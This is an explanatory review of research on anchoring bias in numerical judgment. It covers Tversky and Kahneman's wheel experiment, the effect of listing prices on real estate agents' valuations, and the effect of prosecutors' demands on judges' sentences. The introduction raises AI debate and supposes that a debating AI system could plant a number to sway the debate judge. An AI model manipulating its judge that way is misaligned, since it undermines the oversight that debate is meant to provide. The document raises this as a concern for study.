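# Irrelevant numbers and expert judgment: anchoring in real estate agents, trial judges and the judges of AI debates

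## What anchoring is and what makes an anchor irrelevant

Anchoring is a bias in numerical judgment. When people encounter a number shortly before estimating a quantity, their estimate tends to be closer to that number than it otherwise would be. Psychologists call the number an anchor and the shift towards it the anchoring effect. They have found this effect in answers to general knowledge questions, forecasts, price estimates, negotiations and legal judgments. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, still describe it as very robust.

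Anchoring matters most when the decision is itself a number. Real estate agents price houses and trial judges set prison terms, often after somebody with a stake in the outcome has named a figure. Anchoring is also a concern in AI debate, a method of supervision in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a debate judge, human or AI model, picks the winner. One of the systems could introduce a number to sway the judge. How serious the problem is depends partly on whether training and experience protect people from anchors, and partly on whether the anchor deserved any weight.

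### The wheel of fortune

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it.

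The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that got the number 10 and 45 percent in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

According to LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a study guide to Kahneman's later book, the two psychologists had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65. This does not weaken the result, because they needed two groups with known anchors, and neither number had anything to do with United Nations membership.

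An anchor can be a number that people calculate themselves. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. In five seconds a person can multiply only the first few numbers and must extrapolate from the result, which is larger in the descending version. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending product and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320. Professionals more often get the anchor from someone else.

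### How researchers measure the effect

Researchers test for anchoring with two designs. Some compare people who saw an anchor with a control group that saw none. Others, like Tversky and Kahneman, use no control group and compare people who saw a high anchor with people who saw a low one.

To put results on a common scale, researchers usually report the effect size d, which is the difference between two groups' average estimates divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual estimates scatter around their group's average. As a rule of thumb, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

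The measured size of an anchoring effect depends partly on what a study compares. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), pooled 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants. The average d was 0.58 for comparisons of an anchor with no anchor, and 0.91 for comparisons of a high anchor with a low one. Some of that gap is expected, because high and low anchors pull estimates in opposite directions and the difference between the groups includes both pulls. Bystranowski and colleagues also suggest that people who see no anchor may think one up for themselves, which makes their estimates scatter more and so lowers d. They found signs of publication bias, the tendency of studies that find an effect to be published more often than those that do not. Their correction for it lowers the two averages to 0.40 and 0.62.

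The anchoring index answers a more direct question, namely how far estimates travel when the anchor travels a given distance:

anchoring index = (average estimate with the high anchor − average estimate with the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the average estimate moved the full distance between the anchors. The index for the 1974 experiment, calculated with medians instead of averages, is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36.

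One weakness of the index is that the experimenter chooses the denominator, so an absurdly high anchor can make the index small even if the anchor moved people's estimates a good deal. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), dealt with this by first asking a separate calibration group for estimates without an anchor. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and the high anchor at the 85th. Anchors for the height of a mountain and the population of a town are then about equally extreme, so a researcher can pool the results.

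The index and d can also rank the same effects differently. Langeborg and Eriksson (2016), in *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, tested 144 Swedish students on three tasks: general knowledge questions, guessing men's ages from photographs, and guessing how many objects a glass container held. The anchors were 30 percent above and 30 percent below the true value. The reported averages and standard deviations give an index of 0.28 for ages and 0.33 for objects, compared with 0.72 for general knowledge, so objects look slightly more open to anchoring than ages. But d is about 1.6 for ages and only about 0.9 for objects, because people's guesses at a man's age differ so little that even a shift of a few years is large relative to the normal spread. The index or the raw difference is the better measure of how much an anchor changes an amount of money or prison time, while d better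 shows how large that change is compared with the ordinary disagreement between people.

### With and without a comparative question

In the standard procedure, experimenters first ask a comparative question, such as whether the answer is higher or lower than 65, and then ask for an estimate. In the basic procedure, people only see or hear the anchor before giving their estimate. Most real situations resemble the basic procedure. For example, a trial judge hears the prosecutor demand three years, but nobody asks whether the right sentence is longer or shorter than that.

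In the legal studies, the anchoring effect does not seem to depend on the comparative question. If it did, the laboratory results would mean less outside the laboratory. Bystranowski and colleagues had expected a larger effect with the question. In comparisons of high with low anchors, d was 1.06 with it and 0.78 without it, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. In comparisons with a control group, d was 0.59 with it and 0.58 without it.

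The evidence for anchoring is much better for numbers that someone puts forward in connection with the estimate than for numbers that merely happen to be in view. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2008 paper by Critcher and Gilovich that reported anchoring from incidental numbers in the surroundings. When other researchers repeated one of the experiments with a much larger sample, they found no effect.

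### Four grades of relevance

Anchors differ in how much they have to do with the quantity in question. Four grades cover most of the cases.

- Some numbers inform. Awards in similar past cases are a fair guide to the award in this one, and so is the valuation of a reliable and neutral expert.
- Some come from an interested party, such as a plaintiff who demands a sum in damages or a prosecutor who asks for a sentence. The party probably knows something about the case but also gains if the estimate moves.
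- Some are inadmissible or belong to another matter. Examples are a figure in evidence that the court has excluded, the damages in an unrelated lawsuit, or a prison term that a heckler shouts from the public benches.
- Some come from a chance device, such as a wheel or a pair of dice.

An anchor is irrelevant if it gives no information about the quantity being estimated, or if the person making the estimate must not use it. Numbers of the last two grades are therefore irrelevant anchors, but a party's demand is not, however biased it is.

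Inadmissible numbers are hard to classify because they can be informative. A figure in an excluded document may be accurate, and a statistician would use it, but a trial judge must ignore it because the law has other aims besides accuracy. Bystranowski and colleagues therefore distinguish material relevance (whether the number points to facts that bear on the estimate) from formal relevance (whether the law requires or forbids its use). They had too few studies to keep the two apart, so they used three levels: relevant, potentially relevant (numbers that come from the parties), and irrelevant. They count a legal cap on damages as relevant because the law requires the court to respect it, although a cap carries no information about how badly the plaintiff was hurt.

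### How far a number ought to move an estimate

Letting a number influence an estimate is a mistake only when the number moves the estimate further than it should as evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes this test exact. It compares how likely the number would be to turn up if one answer were true with how likely it would be if the other were true. The ratio of the two likelihoods is the strength of the evidence.

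Suppose a woman is sure that African countries make up either 25 or 45 percent of the United Nations and thinks the two equally likely. Her best estimate is the midpoint, 35 percent. A friend who once looked up the figure now tells her it is 45. She thinks the friend remembers correctly four times in five and otherwise names the other figure. The chance of hearing "45" is then 0.8 if the true share is 45 percent and 0.2 if it is 25 percent. Since she started with even odds, the odds are now 4 to 1 in favour of 45 percent, a probability of 0.8. Her new estimate should be 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 25 = 41 percent.

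Now suppose that no friend is present and a fair wheel with 101 numbers stops at 45. The chance of that is 1 in 101 whether the true share is 45 or 25 percent. The ratio is 1, so the odds stay even and her estimate should stay at 35. The same is true for any other number on the wheel.

An interested party's number falls in between. Suppose a man who has bet on the higher figure tells her the answer is 45 percent. She thinks he would say this nine times in ten if it were true and six times in ten if it were not. The ratio is 1.5, so the probability that the answer is 45 percent rises to 0.6, and her estimate should go to 37. If he would say 45 whatever the truth, the ratio falls to 1 and his number, like the wheel's, gives her no reason to change her estimate.

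This is why an anchoring index can't be interpreted without knowing where the anchor came from. If the friend had named 25, the woman should have lowered her estimate to 29. The friend's two possible answers are 20 points apart and her two estimates are 12 points apart, so her index is 0.6, even though she reasoned perfectly. Tversky and Kahneman's participants had a lower index, 0.36, but they made an error because the correct index for the wheel is 0.

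### Whether the question itself is a hint

One objection to the 1974 result is that people may have treated the number as a hint. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners assume a speaker's remarks are relevant to the conversation. If an experimenter asks whether a canal is longer or shorter than 250 kilometres, a sensible person may conclude that its length is somewhere near 250. In Bayesian terms, the question is evidence about the length. A person who moves their estimate towards 250 is reasoning well and cooperating normally in conversation, even though this looks like a bias.

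The objection has some force. In *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring in the courtroom, Englich (2006) accepts that such hints have an effect in practice. A sentence proposed by a trained prosecutor may well suggest that the right punishment is close to it. But she argues that anchoring can occur without such hints, citing experiments with random numbers. Someone who watches a wheel pick the number knows that the experimenter did not choose it, so there is no message to read into it. In one such experiment, junior lawyers rolled the dice themselves to set a prosecutor's demand, and they still gave longer sentences when the dice produced a higher number.

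It matters that participants can see the chance device at work, because many experimenters only tell people that the anchors are random, and people may not believe them. Langeborg and Eriksson tested the effect of this announcement by telling a third of their students that the anchors were random, a third that an expert had supplied them, and a third nothing about their source. The anchoring effect was equally strong in all three groups, on all three tasks. The students had not overlooked the instructions, because those who believed that an expert had supplied the anchors gave somewhat higher estimates overall when they judged ages and counted objects.

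If people followed anchors only because they took them for hints, the expert's numbers should have had more influence than the random ones. They did not, which is evidence against the objection, but it is not conclusive. Every anchor in this experiment lay within 30 percent of the truth, so a student given a supposedly random figure of 4,127 or 7,664 metres for the height of Kilimanjaro could reasonably doubt that it was random. Langeborg and Eriksson also cite a 2014 experiment by Dowd, Petrocelli and Wood, in which people estimating the distance between cities gave more weight to a figure from geography students than to one from fine arts students. They consider it unsettled whether the source matters. The wheel and the dice are a better answer to the objection, because the participants did not have to take anyone's word that the numbers were random.

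### What happens when the relevance changes

Andreas Glöckner and Birte Englich (2015) varied the relevance of the anchor in two experiments on legal decisions. According to Langeborg and Eriksson, a relevant anchor concerned the case in which participants had to pass sentence, and an irrelevant one concerned a completely different case. Glöckner and Englich concluded that relevant anchors can have a larger effect.

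The effect sizes (d) listed by Bystranowski and colleagues are mixed. In the second experiment, the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was 1.49 for relevant anchors and 0.74 for irrelevant ones, so relevance doubled the effect. The whole increase came from the low anchors. Compared with a control group, the relevant low anchor had an effect of 0.98 and the irrelevant one 0.40, while the relevant high anchor had a smaller effect than the irrelevant one (0.30 against 0.48). In the first experiment, relevance made no such difference. Compared with the control group, the irrelevant anchor had an effect of 0.69, and the two relevant anchors, one from a prosecutor and one from a trial judge, had effects of 0.66 and 0.54. Each figure comes from a comparison of only 30 or 44 people, so the doubling in the second experiment could easily be smaller in a larger sample, or absent.

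The pooled legal studies give a similar impression. Bystranowski and colleagues sorted the effects by their three levels of relevance and got these averages of d:

| Anchor | Compared with no anchor | High compared with low |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| From a party to the case | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The differences between the rows are not statistically significant, and the 0.65 at the bottom right is based on only two comparisons. Outside legal settings, *Age similarities in the anchoring effect in emotion intensity judgment* (2023) found that relevant anchors influenced people's ratings of the intensity of others' emotions more than irrelevant ones did, but that irrelevant anchors still had a significant effect.

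People probably discount an irrelevant number somewhat. By the Bayesian test, though, they should ignore a number that gives no information, and the law requires them to ignore one that it excludes. In the legal studies, irrelevant anchors still had most of the effect of relevant ones.

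## Real estate agents and the listing price

Real estate agents can't look up the true value of a house, so they estimate it from the building and recent sales nearby, often after seeing the listing price, which is the seller's asking price. This anchor comes from an interested party, so it may deserve some weight, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune.

The best-known experiment on the subject is from *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987) by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale. Most earlier experiments had asked people about things they didn't know or care much about. Northcraft and Neale had professionals value a real house, in person, with the documents they would use at work.

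### The houses in Tucson

Plous describes the procedure in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Dozens of agents each toured one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona, one officially appraised at $74,900 and the other at $135,000. The agents had 20 minutes to walk through and around the house. They received a ten-page packet with everything agents normally use to value a home except the appraisal, including the standard summary sheet for the house, listings of other houses for sale in the neighbourhood, and details of nearby houses that had recently sold.

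The packets for each house were identical apart from the listing price. Some agents saw a price 11 to 12 percent below the appraisal, and others saw one 4 percent below, 4 percent above, or 11 to 12 percent above. The agents then estimated the appraised value, a suitable price to advertise, a reasonable price for a buyer to pay, and the lowest offer they would accept if they owned the house. These were their average answers for the $135,000 house:

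| Agents' estimate | Listed at $119,900 | Listed at $129,900 | Listed at $139,900 | Listed at $149,900 | Shift per dollar of listing price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraised value | $114,204 | $126,772 | $125,041 | $128,754 | $0.49 |
| Price to advertise | $117,745 | $127,836 | $128,530 | $130,981 | $0.44 |
| Reasonable price to pay | $111,454 | $123,209 | $124,653 | $127,318 | $0.53 |
| Lowest acceptable offer | $111,136 | $122,254 | $121,884 | $123,818 | $0.42 |

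The last column is the anchoring index, calculated from the lowest and highest listing prices. When the listing price went up by $30,000, the agents' estimate of the appraised value went up by $14,550, or about 49 cents for each extra dollar. The effect was statistically significant for all four estimates, and the results for the cheaper house were similar.

Most of the rise in estimated value came at the bottom of the range of listing prices. When the listing price rose by $10,000, from $119,900 to $129,900, the estimated value rose by $12,568. Over the next $20,000 it rose by only $1,982, or about 10 cents for each extra dollar of listing price. The differences between neighboring listing prices are not very reliable, because the groups were small. According to *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties* (Lin, 2015), 47 agents with an average of nine years' experience took part, which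 is about twelve for each listing price if Northcraft and Neale divided them evenly.

The experiment also included 54 undergraduates, who toured the house and valued it in the same way. *INSIDER*, McMullen's summary of Kahneman's book for property professionals, gives an anchoring index of 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for business students with no real estate experience, in what appears to be the same experiment. (The agents' figure is a little lower than those in the table, perhaps because Kahneman averaged the estimates differently.) The agents were slightly less anchored than the students, but with about a hundred participants the difference could well be due to chance.

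### What the agents thought they had relied on

Northcraft and Neale asked the agents to name the three things that had mattered most in their valuations, and only about one in ten mentioned the listing price. In Kahneman's account, as McMullen retells it, the agents said they had ignored the listing price and took pride in their ability to do so, while the students admitted it had influenced them.

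Plous thinks many of the agents probably did not know the listing price had affected them, though he allows that some may have been reluctant to admit relying on a price someone else had supplied. The contrast with the students fits either explanation, since agents are supposed to value houses independently and students have no professional reputation to protect.

An agent could be honestly mistaken about whether the listing price influenced them. Each agent saw only one listing price and could not know what they would have said after seeing another. Their own corrections may also have misled them. On average, the agents thought each listing price was too high, even $119,900, which was about $15,000 below the appraisal. An agent who has just valued a house below its listing price has some reason to feel independent of that price.

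Valuing a house also leaves room for an anchor to have an influence unnoticed. Pereira da Silva (2017), in *Heurística da ancoragem*, a Brazilian thesis on anchoring among estate agents, quotes the formula for fair market value that Northcraft and Neale gave:

value = (size × average price of neighbouring properties) + condition + other significant factors

Two agents with the same packet should agree on the first term. But they must judge how much to add or subtract for the condition of the house, and which other factors count. An agent who has seen a high price could be a little more generous on each point and have a good reason each time.

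### Whether the agents made an error

*Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) cites the Tucson experiment as evidence of bias and describes the listing price as something that should be irrelevant to the appraised value. Yet it also explains that demonstrations of anchoring use numbers that participants know to be uninformative, so that any influence counts as a bias. The Tucson listing prices do not meet that standard, because the agents had no reason to suspect that Northcraft and Neale had made them up, and all the prices were within 12 percent of the appraisal.

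A real listing price carries information. Gordon and Winkler (2017) point out that it reflects what the seller thinks the house is worth, and sellers may know about a leaking roof or a noisy neighbour that a visitor would miss in 20 minutes. Anglin, Rutherford and Springer (2001) describe the buyer's task as a signal extraction problem, in which buyers must work out how much of the price reflects the house and how much reflects other things, such as the seller's hopes. Some movement towards the listing price was therefore reasonable.

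How much would have been reasonable? Suppose an agent treats the listing price as a second, independent estimate of the value. The best combination of the two gives the listing price this weight:

weight = a² ÷ (a² + s²)

Here a is the typical error of the agent's own valuation and s is the typical error of the seller's price. The weight is also the correct anchoring index. It is 0.5 if the two errors are equal and falls to 0.2 if the seller's is twice the agent's. An index of 0.41 is correct only if the seller's typical error is no more than about 1.2 times the agent's. That is a lot of trust to place in a seller who wants a high price, when the agent is a professional who has toured the house and read ten pages about it. The seller has probably also looked at the same neighbouring sales, in which case the two estimates are not independent and the listing price should get even less weight.

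The students' results support the same conclusion. If both groups were right to consider the listing price equally reliable, and weighted it correctly, indices of 0.41 for agents and 0.48 for students would mean that the agents' own valuations had a typical error only about 13 percent smaller than those of students who had never valued a house. Either working as an agent teaches people surprisingly little about prices, or at least one of the groups gave the listing price the wrong weight.

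Two of the results make the agents look better. First, as the table shows, the Tucson agents moved their estimates a long way for a low listing price and very little for a high one. This would make sense if they reasoned that an unusually low price is more credible, because sellers gain from a high one. Second, all the average estimates were below the appraisal of $135,000, and the agents who saw the highest listing price came closest to it. That was luck, because Northcraft and Neale chose the prices, but it means the anchor did not always make the valuations worse.

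Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, found a less flattering reason for relying on the seller's price. Knowledgeable negotiators often gave too little weight to pricing information that was hard to process and based their expectations on the asking price. Agents can give the listing price a reasonable weight only if they make full use of the other information, and Black's negotiators often did not. The Tucson agents were probably right to move their estimates somewhat toward the listing price, but wrong to move them as far as they did. The Tucson experiment is better evidence that agents misjudge what influences them than of the size of their error.

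### Later experiments

Later researchers have mostly found the same effect, but its size varies a great deal. Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019), in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 0.67 for agents and 0.86 for undergraduates. To explain the difference, they suggest that the agents, who were overconfident, took in the listing price automatically, while the students, who had no idea what the property was worth, deliberately started from that price and adjusted it.

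The indices alone cannot show whether this is right. But if the students reasoned that way, their index of 0.86 may not be much of a mistake, since someone who knows nothing about a market should stay close to the only price available. The agents' index of 0.67 is harder to defend, because by the formula above it would be correct only if the typical error in their own valuations were about 1.4 times that of the listing price.

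Pereira da Silva, whose thesis appears to come from the same project, found a much smaller effect. She showed 30 agents around Florianópolis photographs and a short description of a 64-square-metre flat. Ten agents saw a price of 310,000 reais and gave a median valuation of 320,000, ten saw 410,000 and gave 350,000, and ten saw no price and gave 345,000. This gives an index of 0.30. The low price lowered the median by 25,000 reais and the high price raised it by only 5,000, the same lopsided pattern as in Tucson. (The thesis swaps its separate indices for the high and low anchors, as its own medians show.) With only ten agents in each group, both the index and the pattern are uncertain.

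*The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions* (Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, surveyed 170 Polish valuers, agents, property managers and academics and found the opposite pattern. Five experts had first valued the flat without an anchor, at 217,000 złoty on average, and the anchors were 78,000 złoty below and above that figure. The average valuation was 195,882 złoty with the low anchor and 267,508 with the high one, an anchoring index of 0.46. Three quarters of the low group gave valuations below about 219,000 złoty, and three quarters of the high group gave valuations above about 224,000. The high anchor moved the average further from the experts' figure than the low anchor did. Credible low prices therefore can't be the general explanation for how professionals respond, although the experts' figure is a weak baseline because it comes from only five people.

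The Polish professionals had little to go on besides the anchor. They read a short online description, and the researchers left out the location so that nobody could use their knowledge of a particular market. This separates two things that people often lump together as expertise: professional experience, meaning training and years in an occupation, and domain knowledge, meaning knowing the quantity in question or values close to it. The index of 0.46 therefore measures anchoring in people who had plenty of experience but could make little use of their domain knowledge.

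Kazak and colleagues also conclude that professional experience made no difference to anchoring, but their test cannot establish this. They pooled both anchor groups and correlated years of experience with the valuation error, which is positive for estimates above 217,000 złoty and negative for those below. If experience reduced anchoring, experienced respondents would have less positive errors in the high group and less negative errors in the low group, and the two trends would largely cancel out in the pooled data. One would therefore expect the near-zero correlation they found whether or not experience helps.

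At least one study has found property experts who resisted an anchor. In *Efeitos da ancoragem em julgamentos e decisões no mercado imobiliário*, Tronco (2012) gave 324 people, some of them property experts, one task within the experts' field and one outside it. The non-experts showed anchoring in both tasks. The experts showed no statistically significant anchoring in one of them, apparently the property task, since Tronco contrasts the result with Northcraft and Neale's. The study may still have missed a modest effect.

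None of these experiments gave professionals a price that they knew to be meaningless. Kazak and colleagues cite a historical study that comes closer to doing so. It found that in an 1875 property survey of Istanbul, the valuations of otherwise identical properties differed systematically with irrelevant details such as the door number. The surveyors were doing their real job, and nobody was trying to influence them. A door number may give a little information about where on a street a house stands, but it is far less informative than a seller's price.

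### Why sale prices move so much less

If agents and buyers raise their valuations by 40 cents for every extra dollar on the listing price, sellers should be able to gain a lot by overpricing. Bucchianeri and Minson (2013), in *A Homeowner's Dilemma*, looked for this effect in more than 14,000 home sales, controlling for each house's observable features, location and sale date. Higher starting prices were associated with higher sale prices, as anchoring predicts. But for the average home, overpricing by 10 to 20 percent was associated with a sale price only $117 to $163 higher.

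Overpricing a $135,000 house by 10 to 20 percent adds $13,500 to $27,000 to the listing price. With an anchoring index of 0.41, that would raise estimates by about $5,500 to $11,000. In the sales data, the gain is about one cent or less per dollar of overpricing, so the laboratory effect is roughly fifty times as large.

The two figures differ largely because they measure different things. The index measures how much a price changes the estimate of a person who has to give one. A sale price results from a search and a negotiation, and buyers who find a house too expensive can look elsewhere. Bucchianeri and Minson note that research on auctions predicts the opposite of anchoring, because a low starting price attracts more bidders, who then bid the price up. A high listing price may therefore raise what each interested buyer is willing to pay but reduce the number of interested buyers. The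 $117 to $163 would then be the net effect, and the anchoring effect on each buyer could be much larger.

Buyers also see more than one price. They may visit a dozen houses in a few weeks, and an overpriced one stands out next to similar houses that cost less. Each agent in Tucson saw a single listing price for the house being valued, though the packet included prices of other houses for comparison. Having their own money at stake probably helps buyers less than these comparisons do, since paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

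Sellers choose their own listing prices, so a house with an unusually good view might have both a high listing price and a high sale price without any anchoring. That would make the measured effect too large, although Bucchianeri and Minson ran further checks and think unobserved quality is unlikely to explain their result. The sales data also leave out houses that never sold. Anglin and colleagues found that a higher listing price means a longer expected wait for a sale, and that houses withdrawn from the market had higher listing prices on average. Even a $163 gain is therefore probably too optimistic an estimate for a seller deciding whether to overprice.

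Bucchianeri and Minson found that the effect was particularly strong in areas where more owners had lost their homes to foreclosure or fallen seriously behind on their mortgages. Forced sales make it harder to tell what a house would normally sell for, so buyers in those areas may have had fewer reliable prices to compare with the asking price.

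## Trial judges and the sentence a prosecutor demands

No later event shows a trial judge the right sentence for a burglary, whereas a valuer can compare an estimate with the price a house eventually sells for. The law sets a range, often a wide one, and the judge has to choose a number within it, usually after somebody else has proposed one. At the end of a German trial, the prosecutor demands a particular sentence, the defence lawyer answers with another, and the judge decides.

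Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, doubt that trial judges have any stable way to turn their sense of what an offender deserves into months or years. They think judges know that a murderer deserves more than a shoplifter, but work out the exact figure case by case, in a way that depends on context. The legal system, they say, assumes that every offender has a correct sentence, which courts measure with some error, and they liken this assumption to the theory of IQ tests. If they are right, a trial judge has no fixed quantity in mind to measure, and a prosecutor's demand can help shape the sentence.

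### How much sentences differ for the same case

Trial judges disagree a great deal even when they read the same file. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack worked with legal experts to write two cases for their experiments, one about a shoplifting and one about an alleged rape. The files contained statements by the victim, the defendant and the witnesses, as well as medical and psychological opinions, and participants considered them realistic and complete. Englich reports that experienced trial judges' decisions ranged from acquittal to 15 months in prison in the shoplifting case, and from acquittal to five and a half years in the rape case. Most of these experiments varied the prosecutor's demand, so anchoring may account for some of the spread.

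Another weakness of hypothetical cases is that busy trial judges may not take them seriously. Andrzej Uhl, a doctoral student at Cambridge, calls the answers "cheap talk". In *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, Uhl and Pickett (2026) avoided the problem by using an exam that Polish judicial candidates have to take early in their careers. The 232 candidates' career prospects depended on the result, and they had 390 minutes to read a court file of more than 100 pages, sentence the defendant and justify the sentence at length.

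The candidates did not even agree on the type of punishment. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54 percent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent an unsuspended prison term and 5 percent a fine. The largest fines were many times the smallest, and prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. Anchors in the file cannot explain these differences, because every candidate read the same numbers. Experienced trial judges might agree more closely, but the candidates had good reason to be careful. This much disagreement leaves plenty of room for a prosecutor's demand to shift a sentence.

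### The experiments of Englich and Mussweiler

Englich and Mussweiler (2001) tested the effect of a prosecutor's demand in three studies, published as *Sentencing Under Uncertainty*. InThinking's *Englich and Mussweiler (2001)*, a page for psychology students, describes the first. The participants were 19 young trial judges with an average of about nine months' experience. They read the rape file and the relevant parts of the penal code, and spent about 15 minutes forming an opinion. They then received a questionnaire in which the prosecutor's demand was 2 months for half of them and 34 months for the other half. They marked the demand as too low, adequate or too high, and then gave their own sentence.

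The average sentence was 18.78 months after the low demand and 28.70 months after the high one. Dividing this 9.92-month difference by the 32-month gap between the demands gives an anchoring index of 0.31. The standard deviations were 9.11 and 6.53 months, which gives a d of about 1.25. These are large effects, but with only nine or ten people per group, the data are compatible with a true difference of between about 2 and 18 months.

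It is less clear which of the two demands had more influence. Before the study, 24 senior law students had read the case and recommended 17.21 months on average, and the researchers chose demands roughly equally far above and below that. Trial judges who saw the low demand gave sentences slightly above the students' average, and those who saw the high demand gave sentences 11 months above it. Kim and Chae (2017) conclude in *Anchoring Effect of the Prosecutor's Demand on Sentence* that trial judges depend more on the prosecutor when the sentence is heavy. But students are a poor substitute for a control group of trial judges. If the young trial judges would have given about 24 months without any demand, the two demands changed their sentences by the same amount.

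A Korean experiment that Kim and Chae describe had the opposite pattern. Park, Kim and Han (2005) gave 158 trial judges in Daejeon a hypothetical case with no demand, a demand of two years, or a demand of ten years. The usual sentence was 57 months. Sentences were 15 months shorter than that with the low demand. With the high demand, they were about half of what the prosecutor wanted, only a few months longer than usual. The two experiments give no good reason to think that high demands generally shift sentences more than low ones.

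Englich and Mussweiler tested whether the young German trial judges had followed the demand out of respect for the prosecutor's training. They had a first-year computer science student play the prosecutor, told the participants so, and had the student demand either 12 or 34 months. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports that trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience gave sentences almost 8 months longer after the higher demand. Law students' sentences shifted to a similar degree.

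Secondary accounts tend to mix up these studies. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (Berthet, 2022) gives average sentences of 24.41 and 17.64 months for demands of 34 and 12 months, and calls the difference 8 months, though it is 6.8. The two averages probably come from Englich and Mussweiler's study of the demand's relevance, and the 8 months from their study of experience. The corresponding anchoring indices are about 0.31 and 0.35, so the computer science student had roughly as much influence as the prosecutor in the study of young trial judges.

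Englich and Mussweiler concluded that the influence of a demand depends neither on how relevant people think it is nor on their experience. That is a strong conclusion to draw from samples so small that the studies could easily miss a moderate difference. The student's number was also not quite meaningless, because participants knew that researchers had set up the study and may have suspected that somebody had given the student a sensible figure. Englich thinks this unlikely, but it was one reason for the later experiments in which dice set the demand.

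### What court files show

Kim and Chae looked for the effect in real cases, using 2,733 Korean sex-crime trials from 2009 to 2011. They controlled for 22 aggravating and mitigating factors, such as a confession, a criminal record or an especially vulnerable victim. On average, each additional month the prosecutor demanded was associated with 0.31 more months in the sentence.

The experiment with young German trial judges produced the same figure, probably by coincidence. When Kim and Chae allowed for the type of sex crime, their figure rose to 0.46, and when they analysed the types separately it ranged from 0.18 to 0.89.

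Their main claim is that trial judges follow the prosecutor more closely in serious cases. For each extra month demanded, the sentence rose by 0.25 months at the bottom tenth of the range of sentences and by 0.78 months at the top tenth. They attribute this to the burden of responsibility, arguing that a trial judge who fears making a grave mistake would rather share the decision with the prosecutor.

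The method does not quite support that reading. Kim and Chae used quantile regression, which compares each sentence with others that had similar demands and similar case factors. The top tenth are therefore sentences that were long compared with those in similar cases, not necessarily sentences for the worst crimes. If lenient trial judges always imposed a quarter of what the prosecutor asked for and severe ones three quarters, whatever the crime, quantile regression would produce much the same rising figures.

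An older study fits the idea of shared responsibility better. Martin and Alonso (1997) examined real sentences for sexual crimes. According to Kim and Chae's summary, they found that trial judges stayed close to the prosecutor's demand in cases of rape and crimes against minors, but found no significant link between demand and sentence for attempted rape or for sexual intercourse by abuse of occupational authority. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005) also analysed court files and found that trial judges gave the demand a great deal of weight.

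### Worse crimes and higher demands

Prosecutors ask for longer sentences when the crime is worse, which is a problem for all of these court-file studies. A trial judge who never hears the prosecutor's demand might impose 16 months in a mild assault case where the prosecutor asks for 24, and 32 months in a severe one where the prosecutor asks for 48. The sentence rises by two thirds of a month for each extra month demanded, even though the demand had no influence, because the judge and the prosecutor were responding to the same facts.

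Kim and Chae's 22 factors remove part of this problem. But each factor is only a yes or a no, so it doesn't record differences of degree. One defendant may confess at the first interview and another on the last day of the trial. Both confessions count as a yes in the regression, although the prosecutor and the trial judge know the difference.

Trial judges can also influence what prosecutors demand. A prosecutor who has spent years in the same courthouse knows roughly what its judges impose and may set demands accordingly. Kim and Chae acknowledge that their analysis cannot rule this out. Demands and sentences would then match closely even if the demands had no effect on the judges.

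Experiments avoid both problems because the researchers change the demand while the case stays the same. A next step would be to combine the two kinds of study, for example by giving candidates in an exam like the Polish one identical files with different demands. Until then, the experiments are the better evidence that a demand affects the sentence, and the pattern in real court files is consistent with that effect.

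### Bail

Decisions about bail, the release of a defendant before trial, offer a partial check on the problem of worse cases. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) compared two models of judges' bail decisions in two courts: a complex model based on the principles of due process, and a simple rule that relied on what the police, the prosecution or the previous bench had decided. The simple rule predicted the judges' decisions better. Dhami describes this reliance on earlier decisions as "passing the buck".

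Dhami also found that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. If the prosecution's position has little to do with the facts, the facts are unlikely to explain why the court agrees with it. This removes much of the difficulty with the Korean data, at least for the characteristics Dhami recorded.

Dhami did not study anchoring in the strict sense, however, because the prosecution either opposes bail or asks for conditions, and neither is a number. Courts evidently follow the prosecution even when it gives no number, so some of the agreement between the sentences prosecutors demand and those judges impose probably also comes from ordinary deference.

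Ebbesen and Konecni studied how judges in American felony courts set the amount of bail. According to Berthet, the judges considered relevant information such as the defendant's prior record when they dealt with fictitious cases, but in real hearings they relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation.

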